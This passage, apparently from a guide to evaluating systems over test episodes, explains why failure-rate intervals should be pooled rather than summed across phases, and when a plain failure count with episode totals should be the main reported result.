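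Dividing the results into phases can leave too few failures in each, which gives the phase hazards wide intervals, but the overall rate can still use every episode. Hait shows that building the overall interval by adding up separate intervals for each group makes it wider than necessary. With four equal groups, it is at least twice as wide as a pooled interval, so matching the pooled precision would take at least four times as much data. Testers should therefore calculate the overall interval from the pooled episodes and use two or three broad phases, chosen before they see the results.

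The plain failure count should remain the main result when the deployment has the same mix of tasks and job lengths as the test, or when there are only a handful of failures. Five failures spread over three phases, for example, can't show whether the risk is rising. The tester should then report the number of failures, the number of episodes, and how many episodes were still running at the last step.
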